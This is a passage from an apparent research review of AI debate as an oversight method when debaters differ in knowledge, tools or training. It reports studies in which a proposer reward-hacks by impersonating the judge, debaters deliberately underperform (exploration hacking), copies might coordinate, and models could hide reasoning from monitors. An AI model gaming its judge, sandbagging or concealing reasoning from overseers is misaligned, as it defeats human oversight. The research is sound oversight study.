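A judge who reads only Bob's report has no such protection. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an automatic scorer that checked the form of an agent's submission and what the agent reported about its own work, but never compared the data with the correct answers. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty data file with a tidy log scored 0.648.

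A rerun can still mislead the judge. Bob may have rewritten the test so that it always passes, and Alice would have to read it to find out. The test may also fail at random. If it fails in 10% of runs, Bob may truthfully report a pass, while Alice can run it 22 times in private and have a 90% chance of getting at least one failure to show. The software should therefore run the test a number of times fixed in advance and show every result.

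Rerunning an AI agent is less conclusive than rerunning a program. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents analyse identical data several times and reach a yes-or-no conclusion. Two runs of the same model disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which collected 60,000 agent runs, concludes that agents' behaviour cannot be made fully repeatable in practice.

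Suppose Bob reports an agent's conclusion, and the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that he has reversed it. Alice reruns the agent and gets the opposite answer. If two honest runs disagree 20% of the time, the probability that Bob lied is now

(0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

Bob is still more likely to be honest than not, so the judge would need several reruns.

Some results cannot be reproduced. Suppose Bob tells the judge that at 9:14 an airline's booking page showed two seats left on a flight. Alice checks at 9:20 and finds none. Someone may have bought the seats, or Bob may have invented them, and Alice can't look up anything now that would show which.

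If the tool's software had saved the page at 9:14, both sides could quote from that copy, and the observation would be as easy to check as the fare rules. But Bob could still load the page every minute for an hour and cite only the reading that helped him, so the software would have to save all sixty copies.

### Systems that give debaters search and other tools

Researchers have built many systems in which language models search while they debate. In most of them, as in the hidden-profile tasks, the models try to agree on a joint answer rather than win before a judge, so experiments with them can show how much a missing fact matters but not whether an opponent would expose a lie.

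*Learning to Break* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem of "cognitive islands", where agents with different, limited knowledge stick to wrong answers or abandon right ones. Its system, MADKE, uses the original question to retrieve five Wikipedia passages and five Google results, which go into a common pool. Two agents discuss the question for up to three rounds, each choosing up to three items from the pool before it speaks. The system's "judge" only checks whether the agents agree, and another model then summarises their answer.

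With the model Qwen1.5-72B, a shared pool of evidence raised the share of questions on which both agents agreed on the right answer from 57% to 65%, averaged across five sets of questions. The agents agreed on some answer 98% of the time without the pool and 96% of the time with it. They therefore still agreed on a wrong answer in about 31% of cases, down from 41%, and their agreement remained a poor sign that they were right.

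Later systems let the agents' evidence differ. *MAD-Fact* (2025) lets each agent decide whether to search before its first turn, so one may answer from memory and another from new results. It requires a search if the agents then disagree.

In *Tool-MAD*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave two agents different tools. One searched a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searched the live web, and each query returned three documents. The agents saw each other's answers but not each other's documents. If they still disagreed after three rounds, a judge model with access to both sides' evidence decided the answer.

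The table shows the percentage of claims that different pairs of agents classified correctly on four fact-checking sets, with 200 claims from each.

| Tools of the two agents | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None and none | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| Web and none | 60.5 | 43.0 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| Wikipedia and none | 65.5 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
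| Web and web | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| Wikipedia and Wikipedia | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| Wikipedia and web | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

When one agent already had web search, giving it to the other too raised the average score by about eight points. Doing the same with Wikipedia raised it by only about two. The pair with different tools scored higher than pairs with matching tools on every dataset. Its scores are uncertain by about six points either way, so its leads of 11 points on FEVEROUS and 9 on FAVIQ are more convincing than its 5.5-point leads on the other two datasets.

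These results seem to favour debaters who know different things, but the agents were instructed to agree on an accurate answer, so neither had a reason to hide what it found.

Two other studies come closer to debate before a judge. In *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), one agent supports a health claim, another disputes it, and a judge decides. Each agent opens with passages that favour its side, but the system extracts all the passages from retrieved articles before the debate starts, so neither agent can discover something during the debate that the other doesn't know.

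Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, studied unequal access to a tool between the debaters and the judge, not between the debaters themselves. In some debates about school mathematics problems, the debaters had a calculator and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not. The researchers measured the gap between the judge's confidence in the true answer when an AI argued for it and its confidence in a false answer when an AI argued for that. Converted to probabilities, the gap was 68 to 71 percentage points with debate, 62 when the judge worked alone, and 14 to 18 with consultancy.

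The averages combine debaters that had a calculator with debaters that did not, so they don't isolate its effect. The calculator may also have been little help in exposing lies, because the researchers asked for false answers based on mistakes in the method. They did this because models with calculators would rarely add numbers wrongly. The researchers never gave the calculator to only one side of a debate. To test the shared-knowledge assumption, they could have included false answers with arithmetic errors and given only the dishonest debater a calculator.

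### A common pool of evidence

Developers could run all the searches before the debate and give both debaters everything they return, as MADKE does. Alice would then have the notice about the eruption if Bob did. But letting each debater pick only a few items would bring back some of the difference in what they know. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent selected nothing from the shared results in the first round and answered wrongly, then corrected itself after selecting a relevant item in the next.

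The pool also limits the debate to what the first searches found. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat decided whether claims followed from the evidence they all received. The copies could point out details that the others had overlooked, but they could not add a missing source. Their second-round arguments contained little that was new. The median novelty score was 0.068, where 0 would mean no difference from everything said in the first round.

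A pool of search results built from the question alone cannot cover every claim the debaters might make. If Bob says the airline is offering free date changes, Alice may need a search that nobody ran beforehand. The debaters should therefore be able to search during the debate, and the software should add every new result to the pool, where both can see it.

### Equal search budgets

Another remedy is to allow both sides the same number of searches. This prevents one debater from winning by searching more, but it doesn't give each side an equal chance of finding a particular fact.

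Suppose there are 200 sensible queries about the trip and only one finds the notice about the eruption. If Alice picks ten at random, she has a 5% chance of finding it. If Bob claims that all flights are running normally, she can concentrate on possible disruptions. If that leaves 20 sensible queries, ten random picks from those give her a 50% chance. Saving some searches for replies therefore helps her against a false statement. It helps much less if Bob talks only about the hotels, because then she has no reason to search for a volcano.

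In debates where agents were trying to help each other, Jeong and colleagues found some benefit from letting them revise their queries after reading the other's answer. In one case, an agent checking the baseball player Mel Ott's record found only figures for single seasons, until it changed its query to "total career RBIs" (runs batted in) and found the total of 1,860. Revising queries raised accuracy by 2.5 points on FEVEROUS, 2 on FEVER and 1 on AVeriTeC, and made no difference on FAVIQ.

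### Disclosing every query and result

Alice would have a better chance against Bob, the opposing debater, if she could see his searches. Suppose he runs five searches about a hotel. Four return complaints about noise, and the fifth returns a page that praises the breakfast. Bob cites only that page. If the debaters share only the results they cite, Alice sees a genuine page but doesn't learn about the other four searches.

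The software could instead record every query and its results, and immediately send the record to both debaters. This resembles the legal duty in some countries to disclose documents that harm one's own case, except that Bob doesn't decide what to hand over. Alice could then quote the complaints. She would also learn which subjects Bob thought worth investigating, which may help her more than ten more searches of her own.

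The record could be long, like a coding agent's history, and Bob could make it longer by running hundreds of irrelevant searches, so disclosure works better with a limit on queries. As with shared recall notes, a liar can also use the record to see which facts the honest debater has missed. None of the systems described above compares debates with and without such a record, so it is unclear whether its advantages would outweigh its disadvantages.

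Bob can also avoid creating a record. If he suspects a problem with the flights but hasn't checked, he can argue for Bali without searching for them. He then never confirms the fact that would defeat his case, and Alice will find nothing about it in the record.

### Rerunning the tool

Rerunning a search is less reliable than rerunning a fixed program. If Alice repeats Bob's query an hour later and the page he cited is missing, the engine may have changed its ranking, so she can't conclude that he invented the page. A saved copy of his results would show whether the page was there.

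The software could also save the results of each query and return the same ones to any debater who repeats it. Zhai and colleagues mention this as a way to hold the search engine fixed while studying an agent's own randomness. In a debate, saved results would remove differences in ranking and timing, but only for queries with identical wording. They would become outdated if the facts changed, so a debate about next week's flights would need new searches as well.

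Zhai and colleagues combined several early queries and required the agents to write their summaries and reasoning in a fixed structure, to reduce the differences that come from the agents themselves. This cut average variation between runs by 22% while keeping research quality high. Most of the variation remained, even though the agents had no reason to search selectively.

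## Debaters with different training or different roles

So far, Alice and Bob have mostly been copies of one model, and any difference in their knowledge came from the session they were in. But developers may train the two sides differently or give two copies different jobs. Some theoretical protocols allow debaters to have unequal computing power. Training can also change which facts a debater has and how well it uses them.

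### Facts and skill

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a shop should accept a change to its checkout program. Bob has an advantage if the developer has trained him on the payment company's manuals and Alice has never seen them, because she lacks the facts. He also has an advantage if both have learned the manuals but only he has practised thousands of debates before this judge, because Alice is then worse at turning the facts into an objection that the judge will accept.

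The earlier model of lying represents these problems separately, with *k* as the probability that the opponent knows the refuting fact and *v* as the probability that its refutation then succeeds. In that model, lying stops being worthwhile once *kv* exceeds 0.44. If both probabilities are 0.9, *kv* is 0.81. Lowering either one to 0.4 reduces *kv* to 0.36, which makes lying worthwhile again. Alice's win rate would be the same in both cases, but giving her the manuals would help only if *k* were the one that was low.

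Debaters can stop being copies of each other in at least four ways. The table shows the expected effects of each, not measured ones. In a debate, a proposer offers and defends an answer, and a critic evaluates or attacks it. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training.

| Arrangement | Likely difference in facts | Likely difference in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for proposer and critic | Small, if both start from one model and train on the same questions | Grows as each practises only its own role |
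| Training only one side | Small, unless the training teaches new facts | Large |
| Earlier checkpoint as opponent | Small, unless later training added new material | Grows with the distance between checkpoints |
| Fine-tuning (further training) on different data | Large, on subjects that only one side's data covers | Depends on the data |

### Self-play between copies

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. The model first learned from transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then debated copies of itself. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate.

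Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The researchers found no such improvement when they trained a lone adviser to persuade the judge. They measured accuracy in debates between identical copies of the same model, so the gain does not show what happens when one side has trained more than the other.

One of their comparisons suggests that the debaters made little use of the facts they shared. In a condition called double consultancy, the judge read speeches for both answers, but neither speaker saw the other's. Double consultancy closed most of the gap in judge accuracy between a single adviser and a debate. As in their one-turn debates, the chance to reply added little, even though both debaters had access to the full story.

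### Training a proposer and a critic together

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives the two sides different roles. A proposer solves a competition-style mathematics problem, a critic responds, and a weaker model judges whether the proposer's final answer is correct. If six of the judge's eight sampled verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles and trains on examples of both in every batch, so the two sides share weights and train together. The judge stays fixed throughout training.

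The researchers studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. They tracked the proposer's reward, the accuracy of its answers, and how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth. When they trained the proposer without a critic, its reward kept rising while the other two measures fell. The proposer learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time.

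With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers.

The two roles had unequal chances of winning even though they shared weights. The critic could read the solution before choosing its attack, and in early runs it won almost every debate by writing long critiques that impressed the judge. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error.

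The reward shaped the critic's behaviour more than its instructions did. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. It often conceded early in training, but under both prompts it learned to attack and quibble over wording. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers compare the critic to a defence lawyer and accept that it may lie. They keep only the proposer's first answer, so only that answer needs to be honest.

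A further experiment separated the critic's knowledge from its ability to use it. The researchers fixed the proposer's solutions and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge seldom changed its verdict. The two rewards are not directly comparable, but the critic seems to have had more difficulty with persuasion than with mathematics.

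Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs to train. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, debate with a critic whose weights were frozen did no better than training without a critic, and the researchers concluded that training both sides together is essential. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in 2026 by imitating training without changing any weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, proof and puzzle problems, and 50 critiques of each solution. The group then selected the solutions and critiques that the judge scored best for each side. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the strongest critiques gave no significant further improvement.

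Both results could be right. A proposer in training can learn a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and a frozen critic can't learn to answer it. Selecting solutions one question at a time doesn't teach the proposer anything. Arcadia notes that training the critic might matter more once the proposer has learned to exploit an untrained one. A frozen critic doesn't lose any facts during training, so any disadvantage comes from its lack of practice against the current proposer.

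### When the critic's knowledge helps the judge

Two copies of a model can also have different usable knowledge because checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tested this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal had a proposer write a solution and a critic, a copy of the same model, decide whether to agree with it. A weaker judge then said whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution with no critic.

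Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems by themselves scored 76% to 91% when checking solutions. A critic can therefore recognise a mistake that it might have made as the proposer. Checking was more accurate than solving in all five pairings of debaters and judge, but debate beat consultancy in only three.

The gains in the table are in points of macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by always agreeing with the proposer. The last column, based on a review of transcripts, shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

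| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone: debater, judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
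| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts.

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the successful pairings from the others. The critic had to be better at classifying solutions than a judge who saw only the solution, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. Their critics were no better than their judges, apart from a 0.7-point lead for Qwen3.5-35B, and the judges checked less once a critic was present.

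Model size alone does not explain this pattern. The gpt-oss debater solved 8.7 percentage points more problems than its judge, and the larger Qwen debater solved 8.5 points more than its judge, but debate helped only the larger Qwen debater's judge. The smaller Qwen debater had a 13-point lead over its judge, but debate did not measurably help that judge.

The researchers also reran the first pairing with the same speeches but a judge as large as the debaters. The judge's score after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while its score after debate barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7. The critic's arguments helped less because the new judge could find more of the errors by itself. Replacing the critic with a second independent adviser didn't close the gap between consultancy and debate either, so the benefit of debate didn't come only from giving the judge more text.

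Five pairings are too few to be conclusive, and the three successful ones also used the most capable models. More capable models tend to be better at classifying solutions and checking claims. The study also didn't test debaters with different weights against each other. It does show that an opponent with the same weights as the proposer can be better than the judge at solving problems and still give the judge no useful information.

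### Arguing against one's own beliefs

The proposers in these two studies chose their own answers, but many experimenters assign the sides. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements, so at least one copy was presumably defending a statement it would have rejected if asked.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's beliefs affect how persuasively it debates. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They asked each model every question five times and treated its most frequent answer as its belief. Of 300 questions, they kept the 145 that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated each other, arguing both for and against their own beliefs,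 with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, it rated the arguments against that belief more highly, especially for clarity and relevance. An argument can therefore be rated more highly and still be less likely to win the debate.

These questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether belief helped the judge find the truth. The debaters were different models, but the effect appeared when the same model switched sides, so it could also arise between two copies that share a belief and must defend opposite answers.

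If the model's belief is true, the copy defending the truth has the advantage. If it is false, one copy sincerely defends a falsehood while the other argues for a truth it doesn't believe, so neither is an honest debater in the sense the honesty argument requires. Suppose the side that matches the model's belief wins 60% of debates. If the belief is right on 80% of questions, the judge picks the right answer 56% of the time. On harder questions, where the belief is right only 40% of the time, the judge is right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

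Letting debaters choose their sides has a different drawback. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose opinions opposed the models' own, the models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to like. A debater that does this may leave an answer undefended even if it knows the answer is true.

### Knowledge that a debater does not use

A debater may also know a fact and fail to use it because training never rewarded it for doing so. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that the model tries. If a critic raises a certain kind of objection in one debate out of 10,000, there is a 61% chance that it will never raise that objection in 5,000 training debates. If the judge rejects the objection whenever the critic does raise it, training will make it even rarer.

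A model could also hold back deliberately. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying some behaviour during training so that training cannot reinforce it. Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied this in 2026 with debaters they had made to underperform on one subject.

In their first experiment, a critic accepted false claims about health, although it could answer the same questions correctly when asked directly. The researchers then trained it with rewards for catching lies. Its ability to catch them returned slowly, and more slowly when the judge was less likely to penalise a missed lie. Even when the judge penalised every missed lie, the critic was behind an unaltered critic after more than 6,000 training steps, though it was still improving.

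In the second experiment, a proposer and a critic shared weights and trained through self-play, with instructions to underperform on health questions. Their answers recovered well on other subjects but much more slowly on health, especially when debates were longer. The debaters agreed with each other less often on health than on other subjects, which is evidence against collusion.

The main cause seems to have been that improvement on other subjects stopped carrying over to health. When the researchers increased the share of health questions from about 14% to half, performance on health recovered as fast as performance on other subjects. Without the instruction to underperform, training on other subjects improved health answers almost as much as training on health itself.

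The DeepMind researchers saw a better outcome with a proposer instructed to give wrong answers, which training restored to about the same peak accuracy as a proposer without that instruction. But they gave the instruction for every problem, so recovery didn't require improvement in one subject to carry over to another. A debater that held back only on rare subjects would be harder to correct, because training would seldom include those subjects.

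Brown and colleagues used small models and multiple-choice questions and introduced the unwanted behaviour themselves, so their results do not show that models hold back in debates without being made to. But they show why a copy is a poor safeguard against a model that holds back. An opponent with the same weights is likely to hold back on the same subjects, and the judge may then take its silence as agreement. The DeepMind researchers say that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win.

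### Joint training, side swapping and opponent pools

Training both sides together keeps either debater from falling far behind in practice. But the DeepMind critic still needed a word limit, and the two debaters in the second exploration-hacking experiment recovered slowly together. Joint training also can't give one debater a document that only the other received.

Another remedy is to debate each question twice, with the debaters swapping sides. Arnesen and colleagues did this when comparing checkpoints, and the model with the higher average judge confidence across both debates won. This stops a debater from looking strong just because it had the easier side.

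Swapping sides does not remove an advantage that moves with the debater. In the vacation debate where only Bob can read the mailbox, he wins for Bali by saying that the passport has arrived, and he wins for Alaska by showing the judge the letter about the delay. Averaging the two results correctly identifies Bob as the stronger debater, but the judge has still reached the wrong answer in one of the debates.

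The double win is at least a sign that something other than the truth decided the result. A judge who read both debates would also find the letter in the second and recognise the lie in the first. But if Bob's reward depended on both verdicts, he might leave the letter out and try to win the second debate another way.

The order of speaking has to change as well. Carro and colleagues found a significant advantage for the second speaker when debaters spoke in turn. They could not correct for it by rearranging the finished speeches, because the second speaker's replies made sense only after the speeches they answered. Developers would instead have to run the debate again with the other side going first.

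Training a debater against a pool of opponents, such as several earlier checkpoints, helps prevent it from learning to beat only its current opponent. The DeepMind researchers tested their proposer and critic against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Both improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycles in which each version beats the last without getting better overall. A larger pool might therefore have made little difference there.

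Drawing an opponent at random from a pool of checkpoints doesn't make a missing fact more likely to come up in a particular debate. If two of ten checkpoints know the fact that refutes Bob's lie, his opponent has a 20% chance of knowing it. Letting all ten reply would bring the fact out more often, but it would also take more compute and give the judge more false objections to sort through. Checkpoints from one training run probably share most of their gaps in knowledge, which is one reason to consider opponents from different model families.

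Each of these remedies makes debaters more equal on average, but they can still differ greatly on individual questions. Suppose 100 debates each depend on one fact, and Alice knows that fact in 50 of them while Bob knows it in the other 50. If the informed debater always wins, each wins half the time and they look evenly matched, even though they never both know the relevant fact.

To find such differences, developers would have to test the debaters question by question. They could ask each one privately about the relevant facts before assigning sides, much as Brown and colleagues confirmed that their critic knew the answers it later failed to use. But a model could fail this test on purpose to hide what it knows, and developers can't list in advance every fact that a debate might depend on.

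## Access to the opponent's reasoning, and rules for claims that cannot be checked

Shared records, equal search budgets and joint training each deal with one source of unequal knowledge. Whatever the source, developers can also let a debater read its opponent's reasoning or question a saved copy of the opponent. If that isn't enough, they can change how the judge treats claims that only one side can check.

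### Reading the opponent's activations

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater the other's activations from earlier steps, so that the debate would become one system competing against itself. They hoped this would help debaters with limited computing power get closer to perfect play.

They wanted each debater to receive these activations as fixed inputs. Networks learn through backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each internal number would change the result. If that calculation ran from Bob's moves back into Alice's activations, training would adjust them to disrupt his play. Fixed inputs prevent this, but Alice could still learn to mislead Bob indirectly. If some lines of reasoning happen to produce activations that mislead him, Alice will win more often when she uses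 that reasoning, and training will make it more common.

Irving and colleagues expected shared activations to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". They don't explain why, but a debater that lies on purpose presumably has to represent the truth somewhere in its activations to avoid it, and a copy with the same weights is well placed to recognise that representation.

Suppose Bob has read the letter saying that the passport will be late, but he tells the judge that the passport arrived on Tuesday. Alice learns about the letter from his activations and accuses him of lying. The judge can't read activations, and a dishonest Alice would make the same accusation against an honest Bob. Bob still gains by lying if Alice rarely convinces the judge, and she needs the letter itself to do that. Reading Bob's activations at least tells her which document to ask for.

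It can't tell her about a fact that Bob never encountered. If he leaves the letter unopened, his activations contain nothing about it.

The paper also says that sharing activations makes no difference in theory, because debaters with unlimited computing power gain nothing from seeing each other's thoughts. This is true only if both debaters can see the whole question. Alice couldn't work out what is in a mailbox she can't open, however much computing power she had, so access to Bob's activations could help her even in theory.

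### A test of access to internals

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) is the nearest later experiment, though it has no opposing debaters. It adds an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights and activations and answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. The researchers trained the observer by checking its answers against what the assistant did, then tested it on five kinds of misbehaviour not seen in training.

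Each score below is the probability that a method rates a random case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a random innocent case. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method of detecting misbehaviour | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Observer with the assistant's weights and activations | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest, then questioned | 0.864 |
| Different, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
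| Model trained to describe the assistant's activations in words | 0.796 |
| Unaltered assistant, questioned directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The very large benefit from shared weights in the last row may be overstated. Those two models did much worse than the outside model that only read the transcript, so training on data about another model may have been a poor way to prepare them. Comparing the observer with the transcript reader gives a smaller advantage, 0.907 against 0.828.

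Even that advantage might not carry over to debate. The observer gained most on sycophancy, where the assistant changes an ethical judgement to please the user, and on cases where irrelevant information about values shifts a numerical estimate. It did about as well as the best alternative, or slightly worse, on two tests that were closer to lying in a debate. In one, the assistant falsely claimed to have run code or to be human, and in the other it changed its answer to a science question when the context was dangerous.

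The observer also did best when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first and then stated a probability, its score fell to 0.823, roughly the same as that of an outside model reading the transcript. The different answer format may explain part of the drop. The lower score may still be more relevant, because a debater has to give the judge reasons.

The assistant in this experiment had no incentive to hide anything from the observer, but a debater would, because it would lose whenever its opponent used its activations against it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that using a monitor as a training signal could teach a system to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it, and in debate the opponent would act as that monitor.

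The judge could instead examine the activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect, for example, whether the model regards a statement as true. A reliable probe would let him check Alice's accusation without trusting her. The DeepMind paper describes ideal oversight as knowing everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output, but reports serious problems with probes. One method looks for an internal pattern that treats a statement and its negation as opposites, as beliefs about truth should. Later work found that arbitrary patterns also pass this test, and that in practice the probes picked up whatever feature stood out most in the data. Probes trained on human labels work well on questions that people can answer, but nobody knows how well they work on harder ones.

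The paper also mentions that it is hard to tell a model's own knowledge from the knowledge of a character it is simulating. This would matter in debate, where a model may be playing an advocate for an answer it doesn't believe. Some reasons may also be impossible to put into words because they come from statistical patterns with no short description. A debater that found such a reason in its opponent's activations might be unable to explain it to the judge.

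### Reading the opponent's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and debate experiments usually keep this text private. If Alice could read Bob's reasoning and it said "The letter says the passport will be late, so I'll claim it has arrived", she could quote it to the judge. The software could confirm that Bob wrote those words, so the judge could check her claim, which he can't do when she reports on activations.

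The quotation would prove that Bob believed the passport would be late. His belief is usually good evidence that it will be late, but he may be mistaken, and his notes don't show whether the letter is genuine.

Bob's notes may also leave out the fact. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* states that models' explanations of their own behaviour are often unfaithful, and it cites a 2026 publication by OpenAI as evidence that written reasoning is getting harder to monitor as models become more capable. Shared reasoning would then reveal less about the strongest debaters, the ones judges most need help with. Training could make this worse, because each time Alice wins by quoting an incriminating note, Bob has a reason to write fewer of them.

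Bob would see Alice's notes too, and could use them to find out what she doesn't know and lie about it. Showing both sides' notes only after the debate would prevent this, but Alice would then need a final turn to quote what she found in Bob's notes.

A reader of *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 report, suggested a more public version. Each debater would first write out its whole argument in language the judge can understand, and the other could then quote passages and ask for the evidence behind them. If Bob wrote that the passport had arrived, Alice could ask for his evidence, and the judge would see that he had none beyond his own claim. Someone replied that the idea works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full, and debate was meant for much longer ones.

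### Questioning a saved copy of the opponent

Under the 2019 cross-examination rules of Barnes and colleagues, a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved just after the statement at issue. The question and answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The debater can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

Barnes and colleagues introduced the rule because dishonest debaters used ambiguous claims and switched between their meanings. In a physics debate, one said that an iceberg's displacement increased when trapped air escaped. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which made the claim true but irrelevant, or the ice and air together, which made it relevant but false.

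The vacation debate could go the same way. Suppose the flight leaves in 18 days, and the passport office takes a week to approve an application and two more weeks to deliver the passport. Bob says, "Expedited service takes two weeks." If Alice disputes the figure, he says he was counting from approval, which makes the figure correct. If she objects that the passport will come too late, he says he was counting from the application, which would mean it arrives in time.

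In cross-examination, Alice questions a copy of Bob that was saved when he made the claim. She asks it whether the two weeks start at the application or at approval. The copy doesn't know which objection she is planning. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes such a copy as not knowing which branch of the argument the debate later took.

- If it says "from the application", Alice quotes the office's rules to show that this is false.
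- If it says "from approval", she adds the first week and shows that the passport will arrive after 21 days, three days too late.
- If it gives different answers when she repeats the question, she shows the judge both. A copy that chose each answer half the time would give the same one ten times in a row in only 1 case in 512.

Suppose Bob alone can read the mailbox, and he falsely claims that the passport arrived on Tuesday and is in a drawer. If he settled on this story before making the claim, every copy of him will give Alice the same answers, so the judge will see no inconsistency.

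More detailed questions might still expose Bob. If he never decided what time the passport arrived, ten copies might invent several different times. He can avoid this by preparing more details or by saying that he doesn't know, as an honest debater might. But honest copies can disagree too. A reader of the 2019 rules pointed out that a debater could exploit this by asking questions so obscure that even honest copies would probably give different answers.

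Alice can ask about a passport directly, but the theoretical argument for cross-examination involves computations with far too many steps for her to ask about each one. The proof therefore requires that she can predict the copy's answers, and she couldn't do that if the answers depended on a mailbox she couldn't read.

A private fact could also help Bob's copies coordinate. Barnes and colleagues worried that cross-examination rewards a debater for agreeing with its own saved copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams made up of copies of one player, where teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on it, so they thought the formal game has no equilibrium. But with a private mailbox, Bob and his saved copies share a secret. For example, they could all invent an arrival time based on the number of the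 first message, and Alice could not predict it.

The researchers' tests avoided most such cases by using physics questions that debaters could answer by understanding the problem. A question about slinkies proved difficult because videos clearly showed what the toy does, but no debater could find a convincing explanation. The researchers did not expect debate to work when a debater's case rests on an observation the debater can't explain. A claim about a letter that only one side has read is also a report of an observation.

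### How the judge can treat an unsupported claim

If Alice still cannot contest Bob's claim, the judge needs a rule for handling it. The table shows what four possible rules would do when only one debater can see the source. A one-sided quotation is genuine but leaves out what matters, for example by quoting only three enthusiastic hotel reviews out of forty.

| Judge's rule | False claim with no document | One-sided quotation | True claim with a document | True claim with no document |
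|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it unless the opponent refutes it | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Ignore it unless the opponent can search the source | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Require checkable evidence | Ignores | Accepts | Accepts | Ignores |
| Reward a justified admission of ignorance | Leaves open | May accept | Accepts | Leaves open |

Under the strictest rule, the judge ignores any claim the opponent can't check. This protects him in the hotel example, because Bob's quotations from the reviews don't count until Alice can read all forty. But if Alice is the one with the mailbox and truthfully warns that the passport will be late, the judge ignores her even if she shows him the letter, and the traveller books a trip to Bali. Her warning would count if she gave Bob access to the whole mailbox, so the rule does the most harm when privacy or technical limits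 prevent this.

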